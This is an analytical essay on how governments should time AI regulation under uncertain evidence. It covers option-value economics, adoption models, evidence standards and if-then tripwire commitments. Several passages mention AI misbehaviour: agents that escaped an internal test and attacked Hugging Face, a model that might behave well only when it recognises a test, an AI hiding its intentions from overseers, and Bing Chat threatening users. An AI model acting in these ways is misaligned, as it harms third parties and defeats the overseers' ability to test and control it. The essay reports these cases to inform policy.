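The 4% threshold is too low if the government can wait. Early action is better than waiting only if the threat is more than about 7% likely when *q* is 0.3, or more than about 17% likely when *q* is 0.5. Showing that a precaution is better than doing nothing is therefore not enough to show that a government should take it now.

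The result also depends on late action working well. Under the Collingridge dilemma, people may rely so heavily on the technology by then that late action prevents only 40% of the loss. Waiting would then cost 82 even with *q* at 0.5, and early action would be better.

The measure in the last row of the table makes timely evidence more likely but does not address the threat itself. Raising *q* by 0.3 saves 22.8 on average, well above the measure's cost of 3. The measure would still be worthwhile if it raised *q* by only four percentage points. Unlike early action, it also costs little if the threat turns out to be imaginary.

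Companies face a similar choice about whether to adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares deploying a system at once, running a limited pilot and waiting. A pilot uses some resources, but the company learns how the technology works in its own organisation and can still walk away. Waiting also leaves the company free to decide later, but it learns nothing about its own use of the technology.

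### What the model leaves out

This model treats early and late action as alternatives, but a government can often do both. Suppose late action prevents 80% of whatever loss remains after early action. Doing both then costs 52 when *q* is 0.5 and 59.2 when *q* is 0.3, less than either alone. The cheap measure still costs less than this combination, but when *q* starts at 0.3 the difference is small (57.4 against 59.2), and adding early action to the cheap measure would lower its cost to 51.4. A government with good reason to gather evidence may therefore do better by also acting early.

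Evidence can also be wrong. If one in ten imaginary threats produces a convincing false alarm and the government takes late action in response, the cost of waiting rises by another 3.6. The model also has only one decision-maker. A country that restricts its own AI companies bears the full cost, but may prevent very little if a rival builds the same system.

For extinction threats, the model is more useful for comparing policies than for deciding whether a remote possibility deserves a response at all. If *L* is a million instead of a thousand, the threshold falls from 4% to 0.004%, and almost any worry seems to justify almost any measure. Nobody can tell a 0.004% chance of a new kind of disaster from a chance of zero. A measure might also slightly increase the danger, and with so much at stake, a slight increase would matter as much as a slight reduction.

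### Choices that nobody can undo

Economists first studied this problem in the context of wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that people could develop now or later but never restore.

Suppose a government could build a dam that would earn 60 if built now, or 50 if built in ten years. The dam would destroy a valley that is equally likely to be worth nothing or 100, and the government will know which by then. Building now earns 60 and destroys something worth 50 on average, for a net gain of 10. If the government waits, it will build only if the valley proves worthless, so it has an even chance of earning 50, or 25 on average. It should wait, even though building now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

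The gain from waiting comes entirely from learning. If the government expected to learn nothing in the next ten years, waiting would lose it 10 and leave it with the same choice between a dam worth 50 and a valley worth 50 on average. Economists call the value of the information gained by delay "quasi-option value". The OECD notes that it requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn. Claude Henry reached a result similar to Arrow and Fisher's in the same year. Neither result depends on people disliking risk, so both apply even to a government that cares only about average outcomes.

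Irreversibility seems to be a reason for caution about AI, since nobody can recall a model once strangers have copied it, but it can also be a reason to delay policies that are hard to undo. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, pointed out that a society unsure about pollution may want to emit less in case the damage is permanent, or to invest less in pollution controls in case it turns out not to need them. For example, a power company cannot recover the money it spent on a filter if scientists later discover that the gas was harmless.

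With AI, the equivalent of the filter might be a licensing agency that nobody abolishes or a research group that moves abroad and stays there. Dickinson's account of agencies that rarely revise their rules suggests that such costs are real, and the government can partly control them. In the worked example, suppose that half the time evidence shows the threat is imaginary, and the government can then recover 15 of the 20 it spent on early action. The average cost of early action falls from 70 to about 63, almost level with waiting at 62.

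Speed partly determines which kind of irreversibility matters more. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting to cut carbon emissions can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is worth more if learning is slow and the climate could tip quickly. Researchers who use realistic numbers in such models typically find that the danger of irreversible damage dominates, which supports carbon taxes now.

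Harms from AI could grow faster than regulators can learn about them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that if harm may spread exponentially through connected systems, regulators may have to act on incomplete information. If a harm doubles every month, it will be eight times as large by the time a regulator has spent three months confirming it. But the argument depends on how closely the systems are connected, which regulators would have to investigate case by case.

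Waiting also does not always preserve the choice to act later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* repeats a caution from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that a staged decision is a true option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, faces a limited loss in the meantime and still has a real decision to make. A government that could not stop a dangerous AI system after its release would fail this test.

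### Does expecting to learn justify caution?

The Rio Declaration's well-known version of the precautionary principle states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This version is weaker than the one Thierer criticizes because it does not require anyone to prove that a technology is harmless.

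Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked when economic theory supports a precautionary principle. If two societies use the same possibly toxic product and have the same beliefs about it today, but only one expects scientists to learn more, which should use less of it now?

In their model, people consume an amount *c1* now and *c2* later. The damage is

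x(δ·c1 + c2)

where *x* is the unknown toxicity and δ is the share of the earlier consumption that is still harmful. Carbon dioxide fits this description well, because it stays in the air for a long time.

Expecting better information has two opposing effects on how cautious a society is today. If it expects to learn whether a product is dangerous, it can cut back later if the product is dangerous and enjoy it freely if it is safe. This makes the society better off on average, so it has less reason to go without now. But its future is also more variable, because it will respond strongly to what it learns, and people often prepare for a more variable future by holding back.

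The answer depends on two features of people's preferences. Risk aversion, *A*, measures how much they dislike risk. Prudence, *P*, measures how much more they save when their future income becomes less certain. The prospect of learning justifies using less of the product now only if

P > 2A

Economists often assume that people are equally averse to risking a given share of their wealth however rich they are, and call the strength of this aversion γ. For someone with wealth *w*, *A* is γ/w and *P* is (γ + 1)/w, so the condition holds only when γ is below 1. When γ equals 1, doubling a person's wealth adds the same amount to their well-being whether they are rich or poor, and learning makes no difference to what they should do now. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence does not settle even the direction of learning's effect on what people should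 do now.

In one simulation, with γ at 0.5, the prospect of good information cut the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4. When people also could not remove the pollutant later, the best level fell below 2. With γ at 2, and when people could remove the pollutant later, the prospect of information raised the best level of early consumption.

The irreversibility constraint by itself always favours caution, as Arrow and Fisher would expect. But Gollier and colleagues show that the prospect of learning more soon can be a reason to take fewer precautions now, even for very risk-averse people. Their result concerns only how the prospect of learning should change the level of caution. A society with a relative risk aversion (γ) of 2 may still have excellent reasons to restrict a product that is probably poisonous.

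Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, add that people may dislike unknown odds more than known ones. This could also support the precautionary principle, and it seems relevant to AI, since nobody can calculate the odds. Gollier and Treich also warn that some groups may exploit a lack of evidence, for example by calling for precaution when they want protection from foreign competitors.

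### Adopting a transformative technology slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm students.

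Three of the model's assumptions matter most. The planner is risk-neutral, caring only about average outcomes. The damage grows in proportion to the technology's power. And people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

In simplified form, a sector should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × long-run loss if a disaster strikes and the sector is stuck

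Here μ is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In the main example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors would be unable to switch back. The expected loss in the first year is therefore 0.5% of the long-run loss, and the long-run loss can be enormous. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%.

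It is best to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to add others as confidence grows. Adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up later. In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

A better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. A more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong. And when a technology improves very fast, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a delay loses only a small part of them. In an example with a 4% discount rate, going without the slower-growing technology for its first ten years loses about 13% of the total value of its output, compared with about 2% for the faster-growing one.

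This result applies to later stages of adoption and to large damage. Under the paper's formula, the first sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years and the slower-growing one after about 18, because a large gain in output is worth some risk. The last sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology later than the slower-growing one. When the damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

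The figures of 40 and 60 years depend heavily on how soon a disaster is assumed to arrive, so they shouldn't be read as advice about AI. If a disaster would arrive in 2 years on average instead of 20, the same formula gives full adoption of the slower-growing technology in less than 12 years. Acemoglu and Lensman say the right values are hugely uncertain. They also assume that the danger comes from use across the economy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a company's internal test, so a slow rollout to schools and hospitals would not have stopped them.

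The conclusion about companies depends less on exact numbers. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use that harms the public can be very profitable. AI-generated disinformation, for example, might damage democracy while earning money for social media platforms.

A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but officials would need to know a lot about each one. A single tax for all sectors would delay adoption without changing which sectors adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a "regulatory sandbox." Sectors where a disaster would do little harm could use the technology freely, while the most dangerous ones would have to wait until a set date. They prove that some version of this policy is always better than leaving companies alone if companies bear less than the full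 damage of a disaster. Officials would still have to work out which sectors are dangerous.

### What if people learn only by using it?

Waiting is much less attractive if nobody learns anything while they wait. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) stressed that Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. That assumption may be fair for a valley, which biologists can study while it stays undeveloped, but it is less clearly fair for a chatbot, whose effects depend on what millions of people do with it.

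*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn from real use, faster adoption is generally better because they can find problems and respond sooner. The argument is stronger when people can stop using the technology if it proves harmful. As an example of the harm regulation can do, an earlier draft (Gans, 2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it appeared that product liability might be extended.

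People learn about a technology's risks both by using it more widely and by letting time pass. Companies discovered many of the ways people misuse chatbots only after releasing them, but selling asbestos to more customers in 1935 would not have revealed that it caused mesothelioma 40 years later. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In the model, a company learns by scaling up a technology, which it cannot reverse, and by waiting, which delays the benefits.

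One proposal is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far a company may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others, but it can still respond to bad news that only it has by staying below the cap. If a company that gives too little weight to public harm decides to slow down, the public would want it to slow down too. With the right cap, the result is never worse on average than if the regulator had controlled the technology directly using only its own information.

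Governments often announce rules they later regret or fail to enforce. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among policies with the same guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon. The case for it is stronger if researchers can use the extra time to develop safeguards. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't show where to set the cap for a real AI model, who should set it or how to enforce it.

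They are not calling for an immediate slowdown. In June 2026 they wrote that a 2023 open letter demanding a pause in giant AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from building them. The following month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack did too little damage to vindicate the letter, but it shows that a judgement based on the absence of harm can quickly go out of date. A good outcome so far is also weak evidence that a risk was worth taking, because it may be due to luck, as Parson thought it might have been with the risky research.

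In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release an AI product immediately or must test it in a limited trial, or sandbox, and then use the test results to allow the release or withdraw the product. They find that a tax on expected harm does not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each one believes. Taxes work better in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, partly because everyone in it has the same beliefs.

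A trial is useful only if it contains the danger and reveals it. OpenAI's test failed to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and an AI model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. In the simple model, a trial with either flaw might cost 3 and barely raise *q*, or might itself do harm.

### Which work should come first?

Some forms of early action lose less than others if the forecast is wrong. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds of work are best done long before a danger arrives.

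He saw one main reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. A researcher who spends ten years on one way of making AI safe may discover that it addressed the wrong problem, or that others would have solved the problem anyway. She could have achieved more by starting later, when she knew what mattered.

Other kinds of work are worth more if people do them early:

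- **Setting direction.** It is cheaper to redirect a small effort than a large one that has spent years going the wrong way.
- **Building skills and organisations.** Someone who gets training early has longer to use it, provided it does not go out of date.
- **Attracting people and money.** Ord thought one hour spent on recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work, although growing too fast can damage a movement.
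- **Starting work that has to happen in sequence.** Builders can't add the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and some research may be similar.

He was least sure about the last of these, because he did not know how many years ahead such research needs to start.

Ord guessed that specific research in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work that improved direction or led to growth might be worth ten times as much. His reasoning fits the simple model. Money, skills and political influence can increase *q* or *e2* for many threats, so people can build them up before they know which threat they will face.

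Some concrete research also has to come early. Ord accepted that people may need it to find out whether a risk is credible and to persuade others to take the subject seriously. One commenter added that doing research teaches people things they would never learn by thinking about it, and that interesting results attract better colleagues than talk about future results. METR's experience supports the first point, since it learned how hard AI agents are to measure by trying to measure them.

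Ord wanted people to concentrate on direction and capacity over the following decade, then shift towards research on specific risks. He relied partly on an expert survey whose median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. That decade ended in 2024, and some forecasters now expect AI to do all the programming at a leading AI company by about 2030. If they are right, much of the research on specific risks that Ord was content to postpone needs to be done now.

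In *Broad Timelines*, Ord has since argued that nobody should be confident about when AI will transform the world, and that people can plan for a wide range of dates without waiting for certainty. Planning for the average date can be badly misleading. Suppose a danger is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or 25, and convincing evidence will take 10 years. The evidence then has only a 50% chance of arriving in time, and with the earlier figures, the expected cost of waiting is 62. A planner who uses the average date, 15 years away, will assume the evidence will arrive in time and put the cost at only 24.

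## How much evidence should AI policy require?

Waiting for evidence is a good policy only if the evidence arrives in time, and evidence about AI tends to arrive slowly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures that are then hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

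More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They describe what AI can do, what could go wrong and which safeguards exist, but make no specific policy recommendations. Leaving these out probably made it easier for people from so many countries to work together, but it also leaves the hardest question open. Two ministers could accept every finding in the report and still disagree about how sure they should be before restricting a product.

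Researchers have documented the harm from AI-generated media well, but they rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies for dangers that depend on future models. Bengio and colleagues also found little evidence on how well companies' risk management works in practice. Anyone who demands proof of the dangers should therefore hold the safeguards to the same standard.

An annual report on AI goes out of date quickly. The first edition of Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's report appeared in January 2025, and by October they had decided not to wait for the second. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, they explain that they wanted to give policymakers timely evidence. Since the start of the year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%.

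The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. It states that current systems lack the abilities needed to escape human control in a way that leaves people no clear means of regaining it. Five months after publication, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped its agents, so the statement may have been correct, but a minister who consulted the report in August would have found nothing about the most relevant incident so far.

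The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has shared his own opinions more freely. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said at the launch that several concerns had been only theoretical until that year. Speaking for himself, he added that he becomes more optimistic about international cooperation as evidence of the risks grows.

### A trial that ended after the decision

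AI developers may have to decide on safeguards against biological weapons before the evidence is conclusive. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards when they could neither prove nor rule out that the models would help someone make such a weapon. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May.

The next month, researchers began testing whether AI helps beginners do practical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from the same three companies, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Working without human guidance, both groups spent eight weeks on tasks involving skills that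 someone might misuse. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

In the AI group, 5.2% of people (4 of 77) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (5 of 76) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and its members tended to get further before getting stuck, but chance could explain the differences in completion rates on individual tasks. When the researchers later combined results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success about a quarter less likely or more than doubled its likelihood.

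The trial found no significant benefit from AI on its main outcome, but it could have missed one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded in either group that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The results are strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence against a smaller but still worrying improvement.

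The results are even weaker evidence about newer models. Hong and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, nearly six months after the last session and about nine months after Anthropic had to decide what to do about Claude Opus 4. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, but better answers to written questions would not necessarily remove the other obstacles. Beginners may not recognise a wrong answer, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because practical skills are easier to learn by watching. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

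In the trial, models that outperformed experts on written biology tests gave novices at most modest practical help. Specialists and experienced forecasters had overestimated how many participants would succeed, expecting 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to do so. A high test score is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but a poor measure of how much it would help a beginner. This conclusion may hold even after the trial's numbers are out of date.

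### Follow the evidence and produce more of it

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and asked three academic leaders what the state should do instead. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) the following June. The report argues that governments can have good evidence of a danger before anyone has observed the harm, but it does not support or oppose any particular law.

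Bommasani and colleagues would let policymakers use historical comparisons, simulations and tests designed to make a model fail as evidence. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. The example makes prediction look easier than it usually is, because physicists had a well-tested theory of the bomb and there is no comparable theory of general-purpose AI.

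The early internet is a better example. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and by the 1970s researchers were already warning about security. In 1988 a student released a program that he meant only to count the machines online. Within a day, it disabled or compromised between 5% and 10% of them. Governments had focused on individual incidents and left the underlying weaknesses alone. Those weaknesses became much harder to remove as businesses and the public came online.

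Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and one of the California report's two lead writers, had already called for evidence-based AI policy in a 2024 article with sixteen co-authors. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes that article's demand that risks meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. The California report also recommends focusing on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with search engines and other tools. The biology trial measured something close to this, since both groups had the internet.

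Bommasani and colleagues want governments to act without waiting for such studies. They recommend that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outside researchers have legal protection when they test models in good faith, that employees can report dangers without retaliation, and that there be a system for collecting reports of harm. Public information is limited. In a 2024 index, major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release.

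Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but measuring it is slow and often inconclusive. The biology trial took eight weeks of laboratory time and 153 people, and it addressed only one danger. A government that insisted on a result like this for every risk could wait years and end up with very imprecise estimates. The California report warns that the time for effective action may be limited. It adds that if the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, which it says is uncertain, doing nothing now could be extremely harmful.

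### Who controls the evidence?

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, three AI researchers, think that a high standard of evidence favours delay. The companies that new rules would affect hold much of the relevant information and pay for much of the research. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an explanation of the cause. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about recording dangers in writing, because the records may help someone sue them. If companies follow this advice, the evidence a regulator wants may not exist.

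Some harms are much easier to study than others. Researchers can readily check whether a model insults an ethnic group, but subtler bias in how it describes people is harder to find. Past success can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and those flights encouraged engineers to discount safety warnings.

Casper and colleagues also object that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article had industry connections that the article did not list. They are right that readers should have known, although a conflict of interest does not make an argument wrong. The biology trial shows how researchers can limit industry influence. The Frontier Model Forum, a group set up by AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. But the researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began,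 and the funders had no authority over its design.

Casper and colleagues try to avoid endless delay by distinguishing between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, such as which models they may release. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to assess risks and report serious incidents. Food regulation similarly distinguishes between banning an ingredient and requiring a label. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules now.

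Casper and colleagues propose 15 process measures, including registration of the most capable models, independent risk assessments and written shutdown procedures. Many of these overlap with the California report's recommendations, so the two groups disagree less than the tone of the criticism suggests. But Casper and colleagues make these measures sound a little too easy. Registering a model may take an afternoon, but a serious outside assessment requires expertise and access, and METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic.

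Both groups also rely heavily on the examples of tobacco and fossil fuels. Cigarette companies publicly stressed uncertainty while their own research confirmed the harm, and oil companies' scientists predicted global warming quite accurately. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because in July 1976 a demand for better evidence might have spared Americans an unnecessary swine flu vaccination.

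The tobacco and oil companies already had evidence and hid it or played it down. Their histories are therefore a strong argument for making AI companies disclose what they know, but a weaker one for restricting AI when nobody has the evidence yet.

### Protection that works without a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor are more doubtful that policy should use forecasts of catastrophe at all. Their *At a glance* lists a 2024 essay whose title calls estimates of existential risk from AI "too unreliable to inform policy". Casper and colleagues quote one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons, that forecasters have no past data to check such estimates against.

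In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments make reducing uncertainty a leading goal and deal with catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience is attractive because officials can build it without first settling the argument about superintelligence. For example, a hospital that can keep working when its computers fail is better protected whether the failure is caused by criminals, a hostile government, a runaway AI agent or a burst pipe.

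They also fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Suppose a government allows only three companies to build powerful models. If superintelligence never appears, the government has still given those companies a great deal of power, and everyone else depends on their competence.

A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes. Narayanan says in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that existential threats are a valid worry and that he is glad people study them, but he expects AI's effects to spread over decades.

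That expectation has an exception. In July 2026, Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. A government that follows his advice therefore needs a way to notice such a break and a plan for responding. Resilience also has limits, since better backups can help a society recover from a cyberattack but nothing can help it recover from extinction.

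### When proof may come too late

MIRI and others who want an early halt to the development of more capable general AI argue that the first conclusive demonstration of the danger might be the catastrophe itself. They do not claim to have such a demonstration now. With most products, regulators learn from small failures how to prevent large ones. But an AI system that can outthink its overseers might hide its intentions until it no longer needs to, so a long period without trouble would be less reassuring than it is for aircraft.

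On this view, developers should have to prove that their systems are safe, much as drug companies have to test a medicine before they sell it. The comparison does show that societies sometimes put the burden of proof on the maker. But a drug company knows roughly what tests it has to pass. Nobody has designed a test that would show superintelligence to be safe, so in practice the requirement would be a ban with no clear end. Advocates of a halt can reply that developers should not build a system if they cannot say what would show it to be safe.

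That reply is hard to dismiss, but it does not settle the matter. As with Nielsen's paradoxes, an explanation for why evidence is missing is not itself evidence of danger, and a halt would do great harm if the danger is imaginary. New medicines could be delayed or never developed, and a country that stopped alone might fall behind one that continued.

Some supporters of slowing down admit they are quite uncertain. In *AI #195*, a November 2026 blog post, Zvi writes that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also might not. He suggests asking whether a pause would be desirable before asking how to achieve one. That order is sensible because people who think a pause is impossible may otherwise convince themselves it is unnecessary.

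### What are they disagreeing about?

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Narayanan expects capable models to face many obstacles before they transform society, while advocates of a halt fear that an AI system could do irreversible damage before society has adapted to it at all. Better evidence could narrow this disagreement, although *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that people committed to one of these worldviews find the other hard to understand.

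People can also agree about policy while disagreeing about the facts. oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right because AI is *not* a normal technology, since slowing down would let adversaries get ahead of Western defences.

Others could agree on the facts and still want different policies. Two officials might both put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and accept that a halt would cost 300 and prevent 90% of the loss. If the first official puts the loss at 1,000, a halt is worthwhile only when the chance is above about 33%, so she opposes it. If the second puts the loss at 10,000 because he counts future generations, the threshold falls to about 3%, and he supports it. More research on AI models would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about how large the loss would be.

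Casper and Bommasani differ mainly over what happens while a government waits. In a 2024 article, Bommasani worries about committing to a policy before anyone understands the risk. Casper expects companies to use the waiting time to shape the evidence and postpone regulation further. Both describe real mistakes, and which one a government should fear more depends partly on the measure it is considering.

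Who bears the burden of proof is a separate question. If nobody can show whether a model is safe, a rule that allows release unless someone proves harm would let the company release it, while a rule that requires the company to prove safety first would not. A politician who calls for "evidence-based policy" could support either rule.

### Different measures, different standards

A single standard of evidence for all AI policy makes little sense. The more a measure would cost if the danger proved imaginary, and the harder it would be to undo, the stronger the case for it should be. Roughly:

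| Measure | Cost if the danger is imaginary | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | Some staff time | A plausible way for serious harm to happen |
| Backups for essential services | Some wasted money, though they help in other emergencies | A known weakness, whatever might exploit it |
| Extra safeguards on one model | Some refused requests from honest users | Tests that cannot rule out serious misuse |
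| Blocking a model's release | The loss of its benefits | Signs of serious danger that lighter safeguards would not contain |
| An international halt | Delayed benefits worldwide and new powers that may outlast the need | Strong reasons to expect disaster and to think the halt would hold |

The biology case fits this approach fairly well. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its model would help people make biological weapons, and nobody had yet published a large trial of what beginners could do in a laboratory with AI's help. That uncertainty justified extra safeguards, but not a ban on AI in biology, which would have hurt students and researchers. The later trial's result should make people somewhat less willing to support such a ban on mid-2025 models. It does not show that the safeguards were a mistake, because it was still plausible that AI more than doubled beginners' chances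 of success.

Cigarettes are a harder case for the idea that mild measures need less evidence. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had formally linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1966 the government required a mild warning on each packet. Companies had lobbied for this warning instead of a stronger one, and they opposed a proposal in South Dakota to print a skull and crossbones. The warning was easy to justify, but it also helped the industry avoid a better measure. Disclosure rules for AI could have the same effect if politicians treat publishing a risk as a substitute for reducing it. A low standard of evidence for mild measures is therefore only useful if governments go further when the evidence gets stronger.

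The most serious objection, raised by advocates of a halt, is that the measures that would need the most evidence often take the longest to put in place. A government that waits for strong evidence before it starts negotiating a halt may have no time left to agree on one.

The standard can still work if governments decide separately whether to prepare for a halt and whether to order one. The US government failed to separate the decision to make its swine flu vaccine from the decision to inject people with it. Diplomats can discuss how to count chips and inspect data centres without agreeing that anyone should stop building AI, and they need much less evidence to begin those talks than governments need to order a halt.

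## Can rules be set now that take effect when evidence arrives?

Governments and companies that lack strong evidence today can still decide what they will do if it appears. An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that a stated safeguard must follow if an AI model turns out to have a stated capability. Astronomers had a similar rule for asteroids, so nobody had to argue in January 2025 about whether a 1.3% chance of impact deserved a warning.

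Holden Karnofsky explained how rules like this could work for AI in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He has a stake in the idea because he helped METR develop it in 2023 and later took a job at Anthropic, one of the first companies to adopt it. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* covers that job.

### From a threat to a rule

The first paper, Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), works through an example:

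1. **Name a threat.** A future model might act as an expert adviser to someone who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon.
2. **Choose a capability that would make the threat credible.** Karnofsky calls this a tripwire. Here, the model could give a malicious person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, perhaps a 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
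3. **Test for it.** Developers check how close each new model comes to the tripwire.
4. **Fix the safeguard.** A company may release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A company that cannot do both must not release the model or even keep it.

People who disagree about the danger can accept the same rule without settling their disagreement. Suppose the safeguard would cost 40. Someone who thinks models have a 5% chance of ever reaching the tripwire expects the rule to cost 2, plus the cost of testing. Someone who puts the chance at 80% expects it to cost 32 and thinks the protection is worth it. But they have agreed only on what to do once a model crosses the tripwire, and they may well disagree about whether one has.

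### Choosing the wrong tripwire

In the second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky looks for capabilities that models might soon have and that only difficult safeguards could contain. Each capability should also carry a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, he thinks companies should adopt it as soon as the danger looks plausible. AI might make fraud much easier, but banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents, before the losses became catastrophic.

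His six candidates concern biological and chemical weapons, computer attacks, mass persuasion and AI that speeds up AI research. Company frameworks at the time covered similar ground in vaguer terms. One of OpenAI's criteria, for example, was whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training. One tester might decide that a model meets this criterion if it saves a student an afternoon in the library, while another might require it to get the student most of the way to a weapon.

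A tripwire can also measure the wrong thing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 revision, points out that the framework's lower threshold for computer attacks depended on automation, although AI might make human hackers far more dangerous before it could replace them. The same revision removed persuasion from the list of tracked risks. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would rely on its terms of service and monitoring for misuse.

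OpenAI's decision to delete its persuasion thresholds is partly defensible, since Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments work badly for harms that build up through many small incidents. But the top threshold covered a more alarming danger. As thezvi recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, it described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. Enforcing terms of service would be a poor way for a company to discover that it had such a model.

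### Missing the capability

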